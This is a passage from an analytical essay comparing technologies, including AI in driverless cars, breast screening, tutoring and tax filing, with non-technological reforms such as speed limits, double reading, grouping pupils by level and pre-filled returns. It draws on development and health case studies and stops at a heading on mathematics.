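Richard Hillestad told the Senate Finance Committee in 2008 that the model behind the $81 billion estimate assumed 90% adoption, systems that could exchange data, and changes such as restructured work in hospitals and doctors' offices. The figure was therefore an estimate of the joint gain from technology and reform, Y(1,1) − Y(0,0), but people often quoted it as the value of the technology. The researchers had described the savings as potential and said they were not predicting them.

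Seven years later, Arthur Kellermann and Spencer Jones of RAND found little sign of the savings. Their slides, *What It Will Take to Achieve the As-Yet-Unfulfilled Promises of Health Information* (2013), reported that quality and efficiency were only marginally better, if at all. Kellermann and Jones blamed slow adoption, systems that were hard to use and could not exchange data, and providers' failure to redesign care. In RAND's *More Changes in Health Care Needed to Fulfill Promise of Health* (2013), Kellermann said productivity gains were delayed but still expected them.

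The National Academy of Medicine's *Information Technology Interoperability and Use for Better Care and Evidence* reports that many detailed studies found benefits from particular functions, such as prompts to doctors, but none found a favourable effect across the industry. This is a better reason to doubt that the records worked than the $800 billion rise in annual health spending since the forecast, which news reports emphasised. Spending might have risen even more without the records.

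The usual contrast is with a programme in Michigan that asked intensive-care staff to follow a five-item checklist when inserting a catheter into a large vein. The items included washing hands, cleaning the skin with chlorhexidine and removing catheters that patients no longer needed. Nurses were allowed to stop a doctor who skipped a step, and each unit received regular reports of its infection rate. Peter Pronovost and colleagues reported in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 2006 that the average rate of bloodstream infections from catheters in 103 units fell from 7.7 to 1.4 per 1,000 days of catheter use within 18 months.

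Nothing on the list was new, and the programme needed no new technology. But the study had no control group. When England tried a similar programme, infections also fell in units that had not yet joined, so some of Michigan's improvement might have happened without the programme.

The checklist was also much narrower, addressing one kind of infection, while electronic records were supposed to make the whole health system more efficient. The Michigan result shows that hospitals were neglecting a cheap improvement, but not that reform could have saved $81 billion a year. A more useful comparison would be between hospitals that redesigned their work with electronic records and hospitals that did so without them.

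### Is AI the next example?

Some critics already see AI as a substitute for reform. In *Maybe it wasn't the tech after all*, Bowley compares new technology to a branded diet, which works because it gets people to adopt habits they could have adopted without it. Bowley argues that companies need sound engineering practices before AI will help them, and asks whether the credit then belongs to the practices or the AI.

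NUMMI fits this argument better than the best evidence on AI does. At Procter & Gamble, where researchers measured both options, AI improved the average idea somewhat more than pairing people from two departments did. The difference could be due to chance, but the result gives no reason to think that buying AI instead of reorganizing this way would have been a mistake. An AI project would count as a failure like Peru's only if it did clearly worse than a measured alternative.

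### Payment cards in Andhra Pradesh

India guarantees rural households up to 100 days of paid work a year. In the state of Andhra Pradesh, officials recorded the work, and workers collected their wages from a post office that was often far away. Many workers gave their documents to a local official, who withdrew the money for them. An official could report more work than a worker had done and keep the difference, or claim wages for people who had not worked.

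The state introduced cards that stored their holders' fingerprints. In *Building State Capacity*, Muralidharan, Niehaus and Sukhtankar (2016) randomized the order in which 157 subdistricts, with 19 million people, received the cards. After two years, only about half of payments in these subdistricts used the new system, and the estimates cover everyone in them, including people in places the system had not reached.

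Workers' earnings from the programme rose by 24% while government spending on it stayed the same. The share of money that went missing fell by 12.7 percentage points, or 41%. Collecting a payment took 22 minutes less, and workers received their money 6 to 10 days sooner. More households also got work, apparently because officials could no longer claim jobs for invented workers and gave those jobs to real people instead.

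The project combined a technology with a reorganization. Besides issuing cards, the state moved payments from post offices to banks, whose contractors hired local women to hand out the cash in each village. Villagers could collect their wages from these women even without a card, so Muralidharan and colleagues could compare cardholders with people who had no card.

| Change in villages that switched | With a card | Without a card |
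|---|---|---|
| **Time to collect a payment** | 33 minutes less | 33 minutes less |
| **Wages that went missing** | Much less | No significant change |

This suggests that the reorganization made payments faster, while the fingerprints reduced theft. The comparison is weaker evidence than the main experiment, because cardholders were not chosen at random and tended to do more work under the programme. Still, workers had held post office accounts for years without being safe from theft, so the fingerprint check plausibly explains the drop in theft.

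The time workers saved was worth about $4.5 million a year, slightly more than the $4 million the system cost, so the reorganization alone might have covered that cost. The reduction in missing wages was worth $38.5 million, but it depended on the technology. Most of that $38.5 million was a transfer from dishonest officials to poor workers and did not add to the country's total income.

The technology needed a lot of institutional support. The state began the project in 2006. By late 2009, the banks responsible for 8 of the 23 districts had made very little progress, so the state gave those districts to other banks and started again. VoxDev's *Smartcards for smarter payments* describes Andhra Pradesh as better administered than many Indian states and unusually committed to the project. Even so, the government nearly cancelled it in 2013, because local officials passed on far more complaints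 than praise. It kept the cards partly because the researchers showed that 90% of the workers who had used them preferred the new system.

The decision to keep paying people without cards probably mattered too. In a later experiment in Jharkhand, another Indian state, the same three economists studied similar technology under stricter rules, which required people to give fingerprints to get subsidized food. The results were worse. The requirement alone did little to reduce theft, and households that had not registered an identity number beforehand lost about a tenth of their benefits.

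### Voting machines in Brazil and mobile money in Kenya

Brazilians who could not read or write gained the right to vote in 1985, but many still could not cast a valid vote. To choose a legislator, voters had to write a candidate's name or number on a paper ballot, and nearly a quarter of adults were illiterate. Electronic voting machines let voters type a candidate's number on a keypad and check the candidate's photograph on the screen.

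In Brazil's 1998 election, only municipalities with more than 40,500 registered voters had electronic voting machines. Thomas Fujiwara (2015) compared municipalities just above and below that limit, which were otherwise very similar. The machines turned blank and spoiled ballots equal to more than 10% of turnout into valid votes, mostly by enabling less educated people to vote. Fujiwara also found that states where more people voted by machine later spent more on health care, and that less educated mothers there had more prenatal visits and fewer underweight babies. These findings come from comparing states over time, so they are less certain than the effect on valid votes.

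The voting machines worked because the country already had the institutions they needed. Illiterate people had a legal right to vote, and a national system of electoral courts could buy the machines, distribute them and count the results. Better schools would have solved the underlying problem of illiteracy, but not for adults in time for the next election. A paper ballot with printed names or party symbols might have achieved part of the gain, though hundreds of candidates could be running for the same legislature. Fujiwara did not test such a ballot, so we don't know how much the machines added beyond what a better paper ballot would have achieved.

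Most Kenyans had no bank account in 2007, when the phone company Safaricom launched M-PESA, a service for sending money by text message. Customers deposit and withdraw cash at small shops that act as agents. City workers had previously sent money home with relatives or bus drivers, which was slow and risky. Muralidharan and colleagues note that an early study by William Jack and Tavneet Suri found that the service helped households support one another in hard times.

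Suri and Jack (2016) compared places in Kenya where the number of nearby mobile money agents had grown quickly with places where it had grown slowly. They estimated that mobile money had lifted about 194,000 households, or 2% of Kenyan households, out of extreme poverty and led about 185,000 women to take up business or retail as their main occupation. Agents did not open at random, so the estimates depend on the assumption that these places would otherwise have developed similarly. Critics have also argued that the study leaves out debt and the existing businesses that the new ones pushed out.

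M-PESA needed a permissive regulator. Kenya's central bank let Safaricom run it without a banking licence as long as the company kept customers' money in trust at commercial banks. Safaricom also benefited from already being by far the country's largest phone company, which helped it recruit thousands of agents. In South Africa, where bank accounts were more common and the rules required a banking partner, M-PESA attracted few users and closed in 2016. Neither the phones nor the permission would have achieved much alone. Banks could have served some of the same people by opening enough rural branches, but they had decades to do so and found it unprofitable.

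### Does technology only amplify what institutions can already do?

The computer scientist Kentaro Toyama worked for years on technology projects in India and became sceptical of them. In *Technology as Amplifier in International Development* (2011), he argues that technology multiplies what people and institutions already want to do and are able to do. It can't make up for a lack of ability or good intentions, and corrupt officials can use it to do harm.

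Toyama offers no equation, but a simple version would be

Y(1) = m · Y(0)

where Y(0) is what an institution achieves without the technology, Y(1) is what it achieves with it, and m is a number greater than 1. The gain is then (m − 1) · Y(0). If m is 1.5, a school that teaches its pupils 10 units a year gains 5, and a school that teaches them nothing gains nothing. A reform that raises Y(0) also raises the gain from technology, so the two are complements when measured in units of learning.

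Toyama predicts that technology will usually widen inequality, for three reasons. Richer people can afford more of it, and companies design it for them. Better educated and better connected people can do more with the same device. People also differ in what they want from it, and many who get a computer for the first time use it mainly for entertainment.

In two Indian experiments that Muralidharan and colleagues cite, devices that recorded attendance were useful only where an employer was willing to act on the records. A charity that ran schools tied teachers' pay to their attendance, which they had to prove with time-stamped photographs, and both attendance and test scores rose. Another charity piloted a similar scheme for nurses, but it broke down after the public health service took over, because people who benefited from the old arrangement undermined the scheme.

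The six main cases give a more mixed result.

| Case | What was missing | Did the technology supply it? |
|---|---|---|
| **Robots at General Motors** | Managers who could use flexible machines well | No |
| **Laptops in Peru** | Effective lessons | No |
| **American health records** | Redesigned care and shared data | Mostly no |
| **Cards in Andhra Pradesh** | A check on officials who handled wages | Yes |
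| **Voting machines in Brazil** | Many voters' ability to fill in a ballot | Yes |
| **Mobile money in Kenya** | Banking services near people's homes | Yes, together with the agents |

The three failures fit Toyama's claim, since better equipment did not make up for weak management or teaching. The successes also fit part of it, because each depended on an organization able and willing to run the technology, whether a state government, a court system or a phone company.

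But the successes contradict the claim that technology can't replace missing capacity. Brazil's voting machines were most helpful to the people least able to write, and mobile money helped many people who had no bank. Toyama accepts in Communications of the ACM that M-PESA raises incomes in some rural areas by making it easier to send money home. In Andhra Pradesh, the technology worked against the intentions of many of the officials who handled the money. Toyama could reply that it amplified the intentions of their superiors, but almost any outcome would fit the theory if its defenders could decide afterwards whose intentions counted. Many people would also have judged General Motors' capacity to be high before its robots disappointed, because the company had money, engineers and strong reasons to succeed.

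Research on AI also casts doubt on the prediction that the most capable gain most. In the call centre that Brynjolfsson and colleagues studied, AI helped the least skilled agents most and the best ones hardly at all. The company was organized well enough to train a useful assistant and give it to everyone, so technology may need a capable institution and still reduce differences between the people in it.

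In the six cases, the successful technologies took over a narrow task, such as checking a fingerprint or moving money, and required little of the people who used them. The laptops and health records were useful only if thousands of teachers or doctors changed how they worked. This pattern is only a hypothesis, because it comes from cases whose results were already known, but it suggests that AI would replace reform more easily where it can complete a task by itself than where it gives people advice they must act on.

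Capacity can also grow after the technology arrives. In another study of Peruvian schools, which Cueto and colleagues cite, scores rose by 0.02 to 0.03 standard deviations in the first year after a school got internet access, and by 0.06 to 0.11 after five years. That study was not randomized, so other improvements may have contributed. More time did not help with the laptops, but if this result is right, an early trial can miss a gain that comes once teachers have learned to use the technology.

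### Famous failures are not a sample

Three failures and three successes are too few to show how often buying technology in place of reform fails, and published cases are a skewed sample. People write about expensive disasters because they make good stories, but they rarely write about ordinary purchases. Suppose that 100 organizations buy technology in place of reform, and 70 of them do better than they would have done with reform. If people write about half of the 30 failures but only a tenth of the 70 successes, readers will hear of 15 failures and 7 successes. About two thirds of the cases they hear of will be failures, although only 30% of the purchases failed.

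The evidence can also be biased toward success. Suppliers advertise their successes and keep quiet about the rest, and according to a reply to Toyama in Boston Review, he believes a few highly publicized successes explain much of the enthusiasm for technology in poor countries. Governments that let economists run a large trial are also likely to be better organized than most. A Brookings chapter (2021) warns against treating the well-documented failures as outliers, because organizations still commonly prefer new technology to duller and more practical measures. That preference may well be common, but it doesn't show that the failure rate is high.

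A failure rate needs a point of comparison. Most technology projects fail even in Silicon Valley, according to another reply in Boston Review. In 2011, the World Bank's own evaluators found that only about 30% of its projects to extend the poor's access to information technology had met that objective. This figure is more useful than a list of disasters because it covers a whole group of projects, but it doesn't show how many institutional reforms would have succeeded in the same places.

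Successful reforms are also more likely to be remembered. NUMMI and the Michigan checklist are famous because they worked, while few people outside the car industry remember the failure at Van Nuys. Comparing the average technology project with the best reforms would make technology look worse than it is, and comparing a famous app with an average ministry would make it look better.

To get a fair sample, researchers would need to choose cases before anyone knew the results. They could list every AI system that a government's departments approved in one year, record which reform each department had considered instead, and follow all the systems, including those the departments quietly abandoned. They would also need to follow departments that chose the reform. Canada's published questionnaires could provide part of the list, since they already include a question about whether the department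 considered a process without automation.

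## Safety and access claims set against non-AI measures

People often credit AI with safer roads, earlier detection of breast cancer, better learning and easier tax returns. For each, someone has already tried an alternative that needs little or no AI. Researchers have measured AI's effect on the first three, but usually by comparing it with existing practice rather than with those alternatives.

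### Driverless cars and the average driver

Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, runs driverless taxis in several American cities. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel. Waymo compares their crashes with the number human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same parts of those cities, excluding freeways. The first two rows below are calculated from its published rates per mile.

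| Crashes over 271.3 million miles | Expected with human drivers | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Serious injury or death** | 58 | 3 | 95% |
| **Any injury** | 1,023 | 182 | 82% |
| **Injured pedestrian** | 93 | 7 | 93% |
| **Injured cyclist** | 65 | 9 | 86% |

Because there were only three serious crashes, the true reduction could be from about 85% to 99%. The figure for all injuries is adjusted for an assumed 32% of human drivers' injury crashes that are never reported to police. Without that adjustment, the reduction would still be about 74%.

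Waymo has an interest in these results, but outside researchers have found similar ones. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which insurers fund, reviewed reports of driverless crashes from 2021 to 2024 and kept those that a reasonable person would have reported to the police. According to IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), Waymo had 64 such crashes in about 50 million driverless miles, 68% fewer than human drivers, and 81% fewer injury crashes. In San Francisco, Waymo had only 35% fewer police-reportable crashes, though Streetsblog USA (2026) notes that this may reflect inconsistencies in what counts as reportable. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) adds that driverless cars often travel empty, which lowers the injury rate even if the cars crash just as often.

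The average local driver is a weak baseline in one respect, because the average includes people who are drunk, tired or driving old cars. Drivers of the newest cars, many of which can brake automatically, are a better comparison. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) cites a comparison of insurance claims over 25.3 million miles, in which Waymo had 92% fewer injury claims than all drivers and 90% fewer than drivers of the newest cars. These figures imply that drivers of the newest cars had about 20% fewer injury claims than average, so better human-driven cars close only a small part of the gap with Waymo.

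A driver who is always sober and attentive would be a harder benchmark for Waymo to beat. Waymo cannot calculate a crash rate for such drivers because nobody knows how many miles they drive, but in 2022 it published simulations of fatal crashes from around Chandler, Arizona. When another road user caused the danger, a simulated driver who was always sober and attentive avoided 62.5% of the collisions, and Waymo's software avoided 75%. Much of Waymo's advantage may therefore come from never being drunk or distracted. No law can make every driver sober and attentive, so Demsetz would have called this driver an ideal rather than a feasible alternative.

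Waymo's contribution also depends on how dangerous a city is for human drivers. Its cars have 0.67 injury crashes per million miles in San Francisco and 0.56 in Phoenix, while the human benchmarks are 6.71 and 1.95. If San Francisco became as safe for human drivers as Phoenix, and Waymo's rate there stayed the same, Waymo's reduction would fall from 90% to 66%. It would prevent 1.3 injury crashes per million miles instead of 6, because safer streets would already have prevented the rest.

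### Slower traffic, roundabouts and automatic braking

Small changes in speed have a large effect on road deaths. In 2009 the Norwegian researcher Rune Elvik estimated the relationship from many earlier studies:

deaths after / deaths before = (average speed after / average speed before)^k

The exponent k is about 3 on urban roads and 4.6 on rural roads and freeways. If traffic slows by 5%, deaths should fall by about 14% on urban roads and 21% on rural roads and freeways.

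London began to create 20 mph zones around 1990, mostly with speed humps and narrowed streets. Chris Grundy and colleagues reported in the *BMJ* in 2009 that casualties in the zones fell by 42%, after allowing for the general decline in the city. A 2018 evaluation for the British government found that new 20 mph limits with signs but no physical changes to the street lowered typical speeds by only about 1 mph, with no clear effect on collisions in most places.

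Cameras can enforce a speed limit without any rebuilding of the street. *Smartphone-Based Method for Automated Speed Enforcement* (2026) reports that speeding fell by 73% at New York's fixed cameras near schools, but that drivers may speed up again after passing a camera. Roundabouts force drivers to slow down and prevent most side-on collisions. A 2001 study by Bhagwant Persaud and colleagues found that injury crashes fell by 76% where American towns replaced ordinary junctions with roundabouts.

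Automatic emergency braking is a useful comparison because it costs far less than a driverless car, and IIHS research has found that it halves rear-end crashes. It doesn't count as institutional change, though, because it is a technology, and recent versions use AI to recognize pedestrians.

| Measure | Measured effect | Cost | Time to take effect | Political obstacles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Waymo's driverless taxis** | 82% fewer injury crashes per mile | Billions of dollars, mostly from investors | Decades to replace most driving | Permits; opposition from drivers' unions |
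| **20 mph zones with humps** | 42% fewer casualties in the zones | Moderate, per street | Months per zone | Drivers' complaints |
| **Speed cameras** | 11–44% fewer fatal and serious crashes nearby, in a 2010 Cochrane review | Low, as fines cover part of it | Months | Many US states restrict or ban them |
| **Roundabouts** | 76% fewer injury crashes at the junction | Often over $1 million each | A year or more each | Land, and local doubts beforehand |
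| **Automatic braking** | 50% fewer front-to-rear crashes | About $23 per new car to meet the 2024 US standard | 15–20 years, as old cars wear out | A lawsuit by carmakers |

The percentages in the table are not directly comparable because Waymo's 82% applies to all injury crashes its cars have on city streets, while a roundabout affects one junction and automatic braking mainly affects one kind of crash. Per mile driven, Waymo's effect is far larger than that of any other measure in the table.

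The order may be different for a whole country. About 39,000 people died on American roads in 2024. If Elvik's exponents apply, slowing all traffic by 5% would save between 5,500 and 8,200 lives a year. If driverless cars cut deaths per mile by 90%, they would have to drive roughly 16% to 23% of all American miles to save as many people. All of Waymo's driving up to June 2026 is less than a hundredth of one percent of the miles Americans drive in a year. The evidence also comes from city streets, whereas many deaths happen on rural roads and freeways.

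Slowing all traffic by 5% would be politically difficult. In September 2023 Wales lowered the default limit on most built-up streets from 30 to 20 mph, at a cost of about £34 million. Casualties on streets with 20 and 30 mph limits then fell by about a quarter, though there was no control group. In a country of 3.1 million people, nearly 470,000 signed a petition against the new limit, and the government later let councils return some roads to 30 mph. Opposition can fade once people have tried a measure. In three American communities, the share of drivers who supported roundabouts rose from 31% before construction to 63% shortly after. Still, a city that expects its voters to reject lower speeds has good reason to count driverless cars as a large gain.

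The two approaches can also complement each other. Front-to-rear collisions account for 88 of Waymo's 182 injury crashes, and their rate was reduced by only 48%. IIHS found that Waymo's cars ran into the vehicle in front 91% less often than human drivers did, so in most of the 88 crashes a human driver probably hit a Waymo from behind. Automatic braking in those drivers' cars could prevent many of these crashes.

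Nobody has yet compared human-driven and driverless cars before and after a city slows its traffic. Waymo operates in enough places for researchers to make this comparison whenever a city lowers its speed limits street by street.

### Breast screening with two readers, one reader or AI

In most European screening programmes, two radiologists read each woman's mammograms. The Swedish MASAI trial tested whether AI could replace much of the second reading. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the researchers randomly assigned about 106,000 women to ordinary double reading or to reading with AI support.

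*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) describes a procedure in which software gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read the examinations that scored 9 or less, and two read those that scored 10. The software also marked suspicious spots, which radiologists were supposed to display only after looking at the images unaided. Radiologists were told to recall every woman in the top 1% of risk unless the alarm was obviously false.

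The final results cover interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a normal screening result and before the next screening, or within two years. These cancers are often aggressive, so a good screening programme should have few of them. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) reports 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without, a ratio of 0.88 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). The trial narrowly met its aim of ruling out an increase of more than 20%, but it did not establish that AI reduces interval cancers.

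Screening with AI found 338 cancers, compared with 262 without it, and radiologists did 44% fewer readings. Sensitivity, the share of all cancers that screening caught, was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without. The share of healthy women correctly cleared was 98.5% in both groups.

Double reading is a demanding baseline because European guidelines recommend it as the standard. But the trial both introduced AI and let one radiologist read most examinations alone. It had no comparison group in which a single radiologist read every examination without AI.

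Other studies help to fill this gap, because programmes with two readers record what the first one decided. In 99,013 Dutch screenings, the first reader found 616 cancers, 12% fewer than the 698 that the two readers found together (Coolen, Voogd and colleagues, 2018, *Impact of the second reader on screening outcome at blinded double reading*). In Denmark, the first reader alone would have found 85% of the cancers detected at screening (Elhakim, Stougaard and colleagues, 2023, *Breast cancer detection accuracy of AI in an entire screening population*). The loss was smaller in a Spanish programme, where one reader found 137 cancers and two found 148 (*Cost-Effectiveness of Double Reading versus Single Reading of Mammograms*). In these programmes, one reader would therefore miss 7% to 15% of the cancers that two would find.

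Applying these losses to MASAI's control group gives a rough estimate for the missing group. The estimate also assumes that radiologists would still meet to discuss difficult cases as often as they did in the trial's control group, where they did so for 3.7% of women, according to ScienceBlog.

| Per 1,000 women | Two readers | One reader without AI (estimated) | MASAI's reading with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
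| **Readings** | 2,075 | 1,075 | 1,155 |
| **Cancers found** | 5.0 | 4.2–4.6 | 6.4 |

Moving to one reader without AI would therefore save 48% of the work, slightly more than the 44% that AI saved, but would miss another 0.4 to 0.7 cancers per 1,000 women. Compared with one reader without AI, AI saves no work but detects a net of about 2 extra cancers per 1,000 women, up from 1.4.

The estimate is uncertain because radiologists may read more carefully when they know nobody will check their work. Single reading may also cause fewer false alarms, which the table leaves out. In the Dutch data, it led to 23 per 1,000 women, compared with 29 for double reading, although that programme recalled every woman whom either reader found suspicious.

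Even without AI, dropping the second reader seems to save too little to justify the cancers that would be missed. If a reading takes one minute, the second reader finds an extra cancer for every 23 to 45 hours of work. Radiologists' time is also a small part of the cost of screening. Coolen and colleagues put it at less than 10% of the €66 that each Dutch examination cost in 2014.

Saving that time matters less than the 44% suggests. *How much radiologist time can be saved by implementing AI* (Hovda, Holen and Hofvind, 2026) found that reading screening mammograms takes only 9% of radiologists' working time at Norwegian breast centres. Replacing one of the two readers with AI everywhere would free 3.3 full-time posts out of about 71. If the share of women recalled rose from 3.2% to 5.5%, the extra work would take more time than AI saved. MASAI had no such rise. Recalls were only 8% higher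 with AI, a difference that could be due to chance.

A programme could also use a simpler rule to decide who gets a second reader. The Spanish researchers considered double reading only for women attending for the first time. This would have found 138 cancers, one more than single reading. AI seems to be much better than this rule at choosing the right women for a second reading.

The extra cancers found in MASAI cannot all be credited to AI, however, because the good results came from the software and radiologists working together, under rules about who read what and whom to recall. When Elhakim and colleagues tested the same version of the software on its own, it would have had to recall 48% more women to find as many cancers as the first radiologist. In a retrospective British study with a different system, AI alone found 9.33 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 7.54 for the first reader,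 according to Google Research's *Improving breast cancer screening workflows with machine learning*.

It is still unclear how much the extra detection helps women. Screening with AI found 76 more cancers, but only 11 fewer appeared in the following two years (82 compared with 93, according to Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*). Without AI, most of the 76 would therefore not have been diagnosed within two years. Some would have grown and become harder to treat, while others might never have caused harm. Finding a harmless cancer raises measured sensitivity just as much as finding a dangerous one. Encouragingly, most of the additional cancers were small and invasive, and there was no increase in the low-grade non-invasive cancers that are most likely to be harmless. The next round of screening should show whether the AI group has correspondingly fewer cancers left to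 find.

### Three trials of AI tutors

In late 2025 a trial in Sierra Leone tested Gemini, Google's AI model, in 48 mathematics classes with 1,763 pupils. The researchers randomly chose half of the classes in each school and grade. For eight weeks, teachers in those classes used Gemini's Guided Learning feature in about half of their lessons. The feature asks questions more often than it gives answers. Google and Fab AI's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026) reports that scores rose by 0.258 standard deviations more than in classes with ordinary teaching. The 95% confidence interval runs from 0.03 to 0.49, so the gain could be very small or very large.

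Ghahramani (2026), in *Measuring the impact of learning with AI in Sierra Leone and beyond*, equates the gain to 1.2–1.7 years of typical learning. This looks large partly because pupils in poor countries often learn little in a normal year. The conversion implies that they typically progress by only 0.15 to 0.21 standard deviations a year. American pupils of a similar age gain about 0.3 in mathematics, so the same effect would equal less than a year of their typical progress.

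The classes with AI also had a different kind of lesson. The teacher introduced the goals, pupils worked in pairs at a tablet or computer, and the class then discussed what they had learned. All teachers had the same training, but those in the control group continued with standard lessons. The researchers write that the intervention "is not a technological fix". A group with the same goals, pairs and discussion but with printed exercises would have shown what Gemini added. A group with tablets and ordinary practice software would have separated the effect of the AI from that of the devices.

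A second trial comes closer to isolating the AI's effect. *One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) studied 18 middle schools in Tennessee that used Khan Academy, a website with lessons and exercises, together with its AI tutor. The gains were small and similar to those from Khan Academy without AI. Pupils seldom used the AI tutor, so the trial is better evidence about the effect of offering a tutor than about the effect of using one. In Sierra Leone, where teachers built AI into their lessons, 69% of pupils used it for at least the 12 hours requested.

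*The Effects of Course-Integrated AI Tutoring* (Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports the third trial, which covered 30 instructors at an American university. Among sections of the same course, access to an AI tutor lowered final grades by 0.37 standard deviations. Students may have let the tutor do some of the work they needed to practise themselves. Grades also depend on how an instructor marks, so they are a less reliable measure than the independent test in Sierra Leone. The treated students in all three trials had access to AI, but the teaching around it differed so much that an average of the results would mean little.

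### Grouping by level and human tutors

Pupils in one class often differ by several years in what they can do, and many of them cannot follow a teacher who keeps to the official curriculum. The Indian charity Pratham groups children by what they can already read or calculate, whatever their age, and teaches each group at its own level. Abhijit Banerjee and colleagues described several trials in a 2017 article, including one in Uttar Pradesh, where camps run by Pratham's staff and volunteers for a total of about 50 days raised scores by 0.6 to 0.7 standard deviations.

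The method worked much less well when ordinary teachers used it without close support. In the state of Haryana, teachers who set aside an hour a day for it raised reading scores by 0.15 standard deviations but did not raise mathematics scores. In Bihar, training and materials alone achieved little during the school year, because teachers rarely regrouped their pupils.

Good evidence also supports intensive human tutoring. In Chicago, tutors from the non-profit Saga Education taught mathematics to two teenagers at a time, every school day. Jonathan Guryan and colleagues (2021) reported gains of 0.16 and 0.37 standard deviations in two large trials. The tutoring cost $3,500 to $4,300 per student per year.

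| Programme | Compared with | Effect in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| **Gemini lessons, Sierra Leone** | Ordinary lessons | +0.26 |
| **Khan Academy with AI, Tennessee** | Khan Academy without AI | Similar small gains |
| **AI tutor at a US university** | Other sections of the course | −0.37 (grades) |
| **Camps by level, Uttar Pradesh** | Ordinary schooling | +0.6 to +0.7 |
| **Teaching by level, Haryana** | Ordinary schooling | +0.15 in reading, none in mathematics |
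| **Daily tutoring, Chicago** | Ordinary schooling and other support | +0.16 and +0.37 |

The Indian children were in primary school and took tests of basic skills, where large gains are easier to make than on a secondary school curriculum. Even so, the best institutional programmes have achieved at least as much as the best of these three AI trials. But institutional programmes have been hard to expand. In a 2024 review of tutoring trials, Matthew Kraft and colleagues found that programmes for at least 1,000 students had effects a third to a half as large as the overall average.

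AI lessons should be much cheaper per pupil than daily human tutoring and need fewer new staff, so they could be the better choice even if their effect is smaller. They would still need electricity, devices and a teacher who can run the lesson. Peru supplied laptops without usable lessons, and scores did not improve.

AI and grouping by level may suit different pupils. In Sierra Leone, pupils who were already good at mathematics gained more from AI. The estimated gain was about 0.45 for a pupil one standard deviation above the average and about 0.06 for a pupil one standard deviation below it. Pratham's method of grouping by level is designed for pupils who have fallen behind. A school could group pupils by level and give each group an AI tutor, but none of these trials tested that combination.

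One American trial measured what AI adds to human tutoring. Rose Wang and colleagues (2024) gave some tutors Tutor CoPilot, an AI tool that suggests what to say next. These tutors' students were 4 percentage points more likely to master a topic than students whose tutors worked without it. The tool cost about $20 per tutor per year. The effect is small, but we can attribute it to the AI because both groups had tutors.

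### Tax returns that the government fills in

Americans spend about two billion hours and $30 billion a year preparing their income tax returns. Companies such as Intuit and H&R Block now offer AI assistants that answer questions and help people fill in the forms. The government already has much of the information on a simple return, because employers and banks report it. Tax authorities in Denmark, Sweden and many other countries use such reports to fill in the return, and the taxpayer only has to check it.

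Lucas Goodman and colleagues (2022) used a large sample of US tax returns for 2019 to simulate how many the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) could fill in itself. The IRS could have accurately filled in between 62 and 73 million returns, or 41% to 48% of the total, using only the reports it received that year and each taxpayer's previous return. Accuracy was highest for single people and people with low incomes, and lower for people with several dependants.

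Pre-filling would save a smaller share of time than that, because simple returns take less work. The IRS estimates that people without a business spend about eight hours on a return. If pre-filling saved all eight hours on 62 to 73 million returns, it would save roughly 500 to 580 million hours a year, around a quarter of the total. The actual saving would be lower, since people would still have to check the return and many simple ones take less than eight hours.

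Pre-filled returns could also help people who never file. Goodman and colleagues estimated that 12 million non-filers were due refunds worth $9 billion. An AI assistant can help them only if they decide to use it, but a tax authority could send them a completed return.

The evidence is mixed on whether people would accept whatever the government wrote and miss deductions. When Danish charities began to report gifts directly to the tax authority, the number of people who claimed a deduction for them roughly doubled. In Finland, people who received partly completed returns claimed less for some items they still had to enter themselves.

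The reform has stalled in the United States mainly for political reasons. California tested pre-filled returns in 2005, and more than 90% of the users who answered a survey said they would use them again. The next year, after Intuit lobbied against the programme, the legislature declined to extend it, though the state later revived it on a modest scale. In 2002, the IRS promised not to build its own filing system if software companies offered free versions to people on lower incomes. About 70% of taxpayers qualified for these, but fewer than 3% used them in a typical year. The IRS dropped the promise in 2019.

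In 2024 the IRS opened Direct File, a free website for filing simple returns. It took people through the questions and, in its second year, could import some of their data. About 141,000 people used it in 2024 and 297,000 in 2025, when it covered 25 states. The new administration then closed it. Tax software companies had opposed it, and some opponents of high taxes argue that paying tax should not become so easy that people stop noticing it. The IRS also has a practical problem because it receives some reports after many people have filed.

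There is much less evidence about AI. In 2025 the software company Column Tax tested leading models on simplified federal returns, and the best got fewer than a third entirely right. Models have improved a great deal since then, so that figure is out of date. But even perfect accuracy on a test would not show how much time or money AI saves people who could otherwise use ordinary tax software. No published trial appears to compare AI help with ordinary software or a pre-filled return.

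Taxpayers cannot make the IRS fill in their returns, so the right comparison for them is between AI and the software available now, and AI may help a lot. Congress could order the IRS to pre-fill returns, so it should compare AI with that reform. AI would then add little for the 41% to 48% of returns that the IRS could complete from its own records. It could still add a good deal for the rest, such as those of self-employed people whose receipts the government never sees.

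### Where AI's net contribution looks large

| Claim | Baseline so far | Missing comparison | AI's net contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Driverless cars are safer** | Average local drivers; newest cars | Human drivers on slower, redesigned streets | Large per mile on city streets; tiny nationally so far |
| **AI finds more breast cancers** | Two readers | One reader without AI, in the same trial | Large for detection; unmeasured for deaths |
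| **AI saves radiologists' work** | Two readers | The same | None against one reader; small as a share of all their work |
| **AI tutors improve learning** | Ordinary lessons; Khan Academy without AI | The same lessons without AI; teaching by level | Small in Tennessee; negative at the university; unmeasured in Sierra Leone |
| **AI makes tax filing easier** | None in a published trial | Pre-filled returns | Unmeasured; probably small for simple returns |

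The comparison missing from the Sierra Leone trial would be the cheapest to make, because Google and Fab AI are already planning trials in other countries and could add a group of classes that gets the same paired lessons with printed exercises.

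## Faster science: what AI adds and what reform could add

Most discoveries would have come eventually without the person or machine that made them first. So when AI proves a theorem or designs a drug, its net contribution is mostly the extra years people would have needed without it. Better funding, larger collaborations or different rules might also have shortened that wait.

### Three old problems in mathematics

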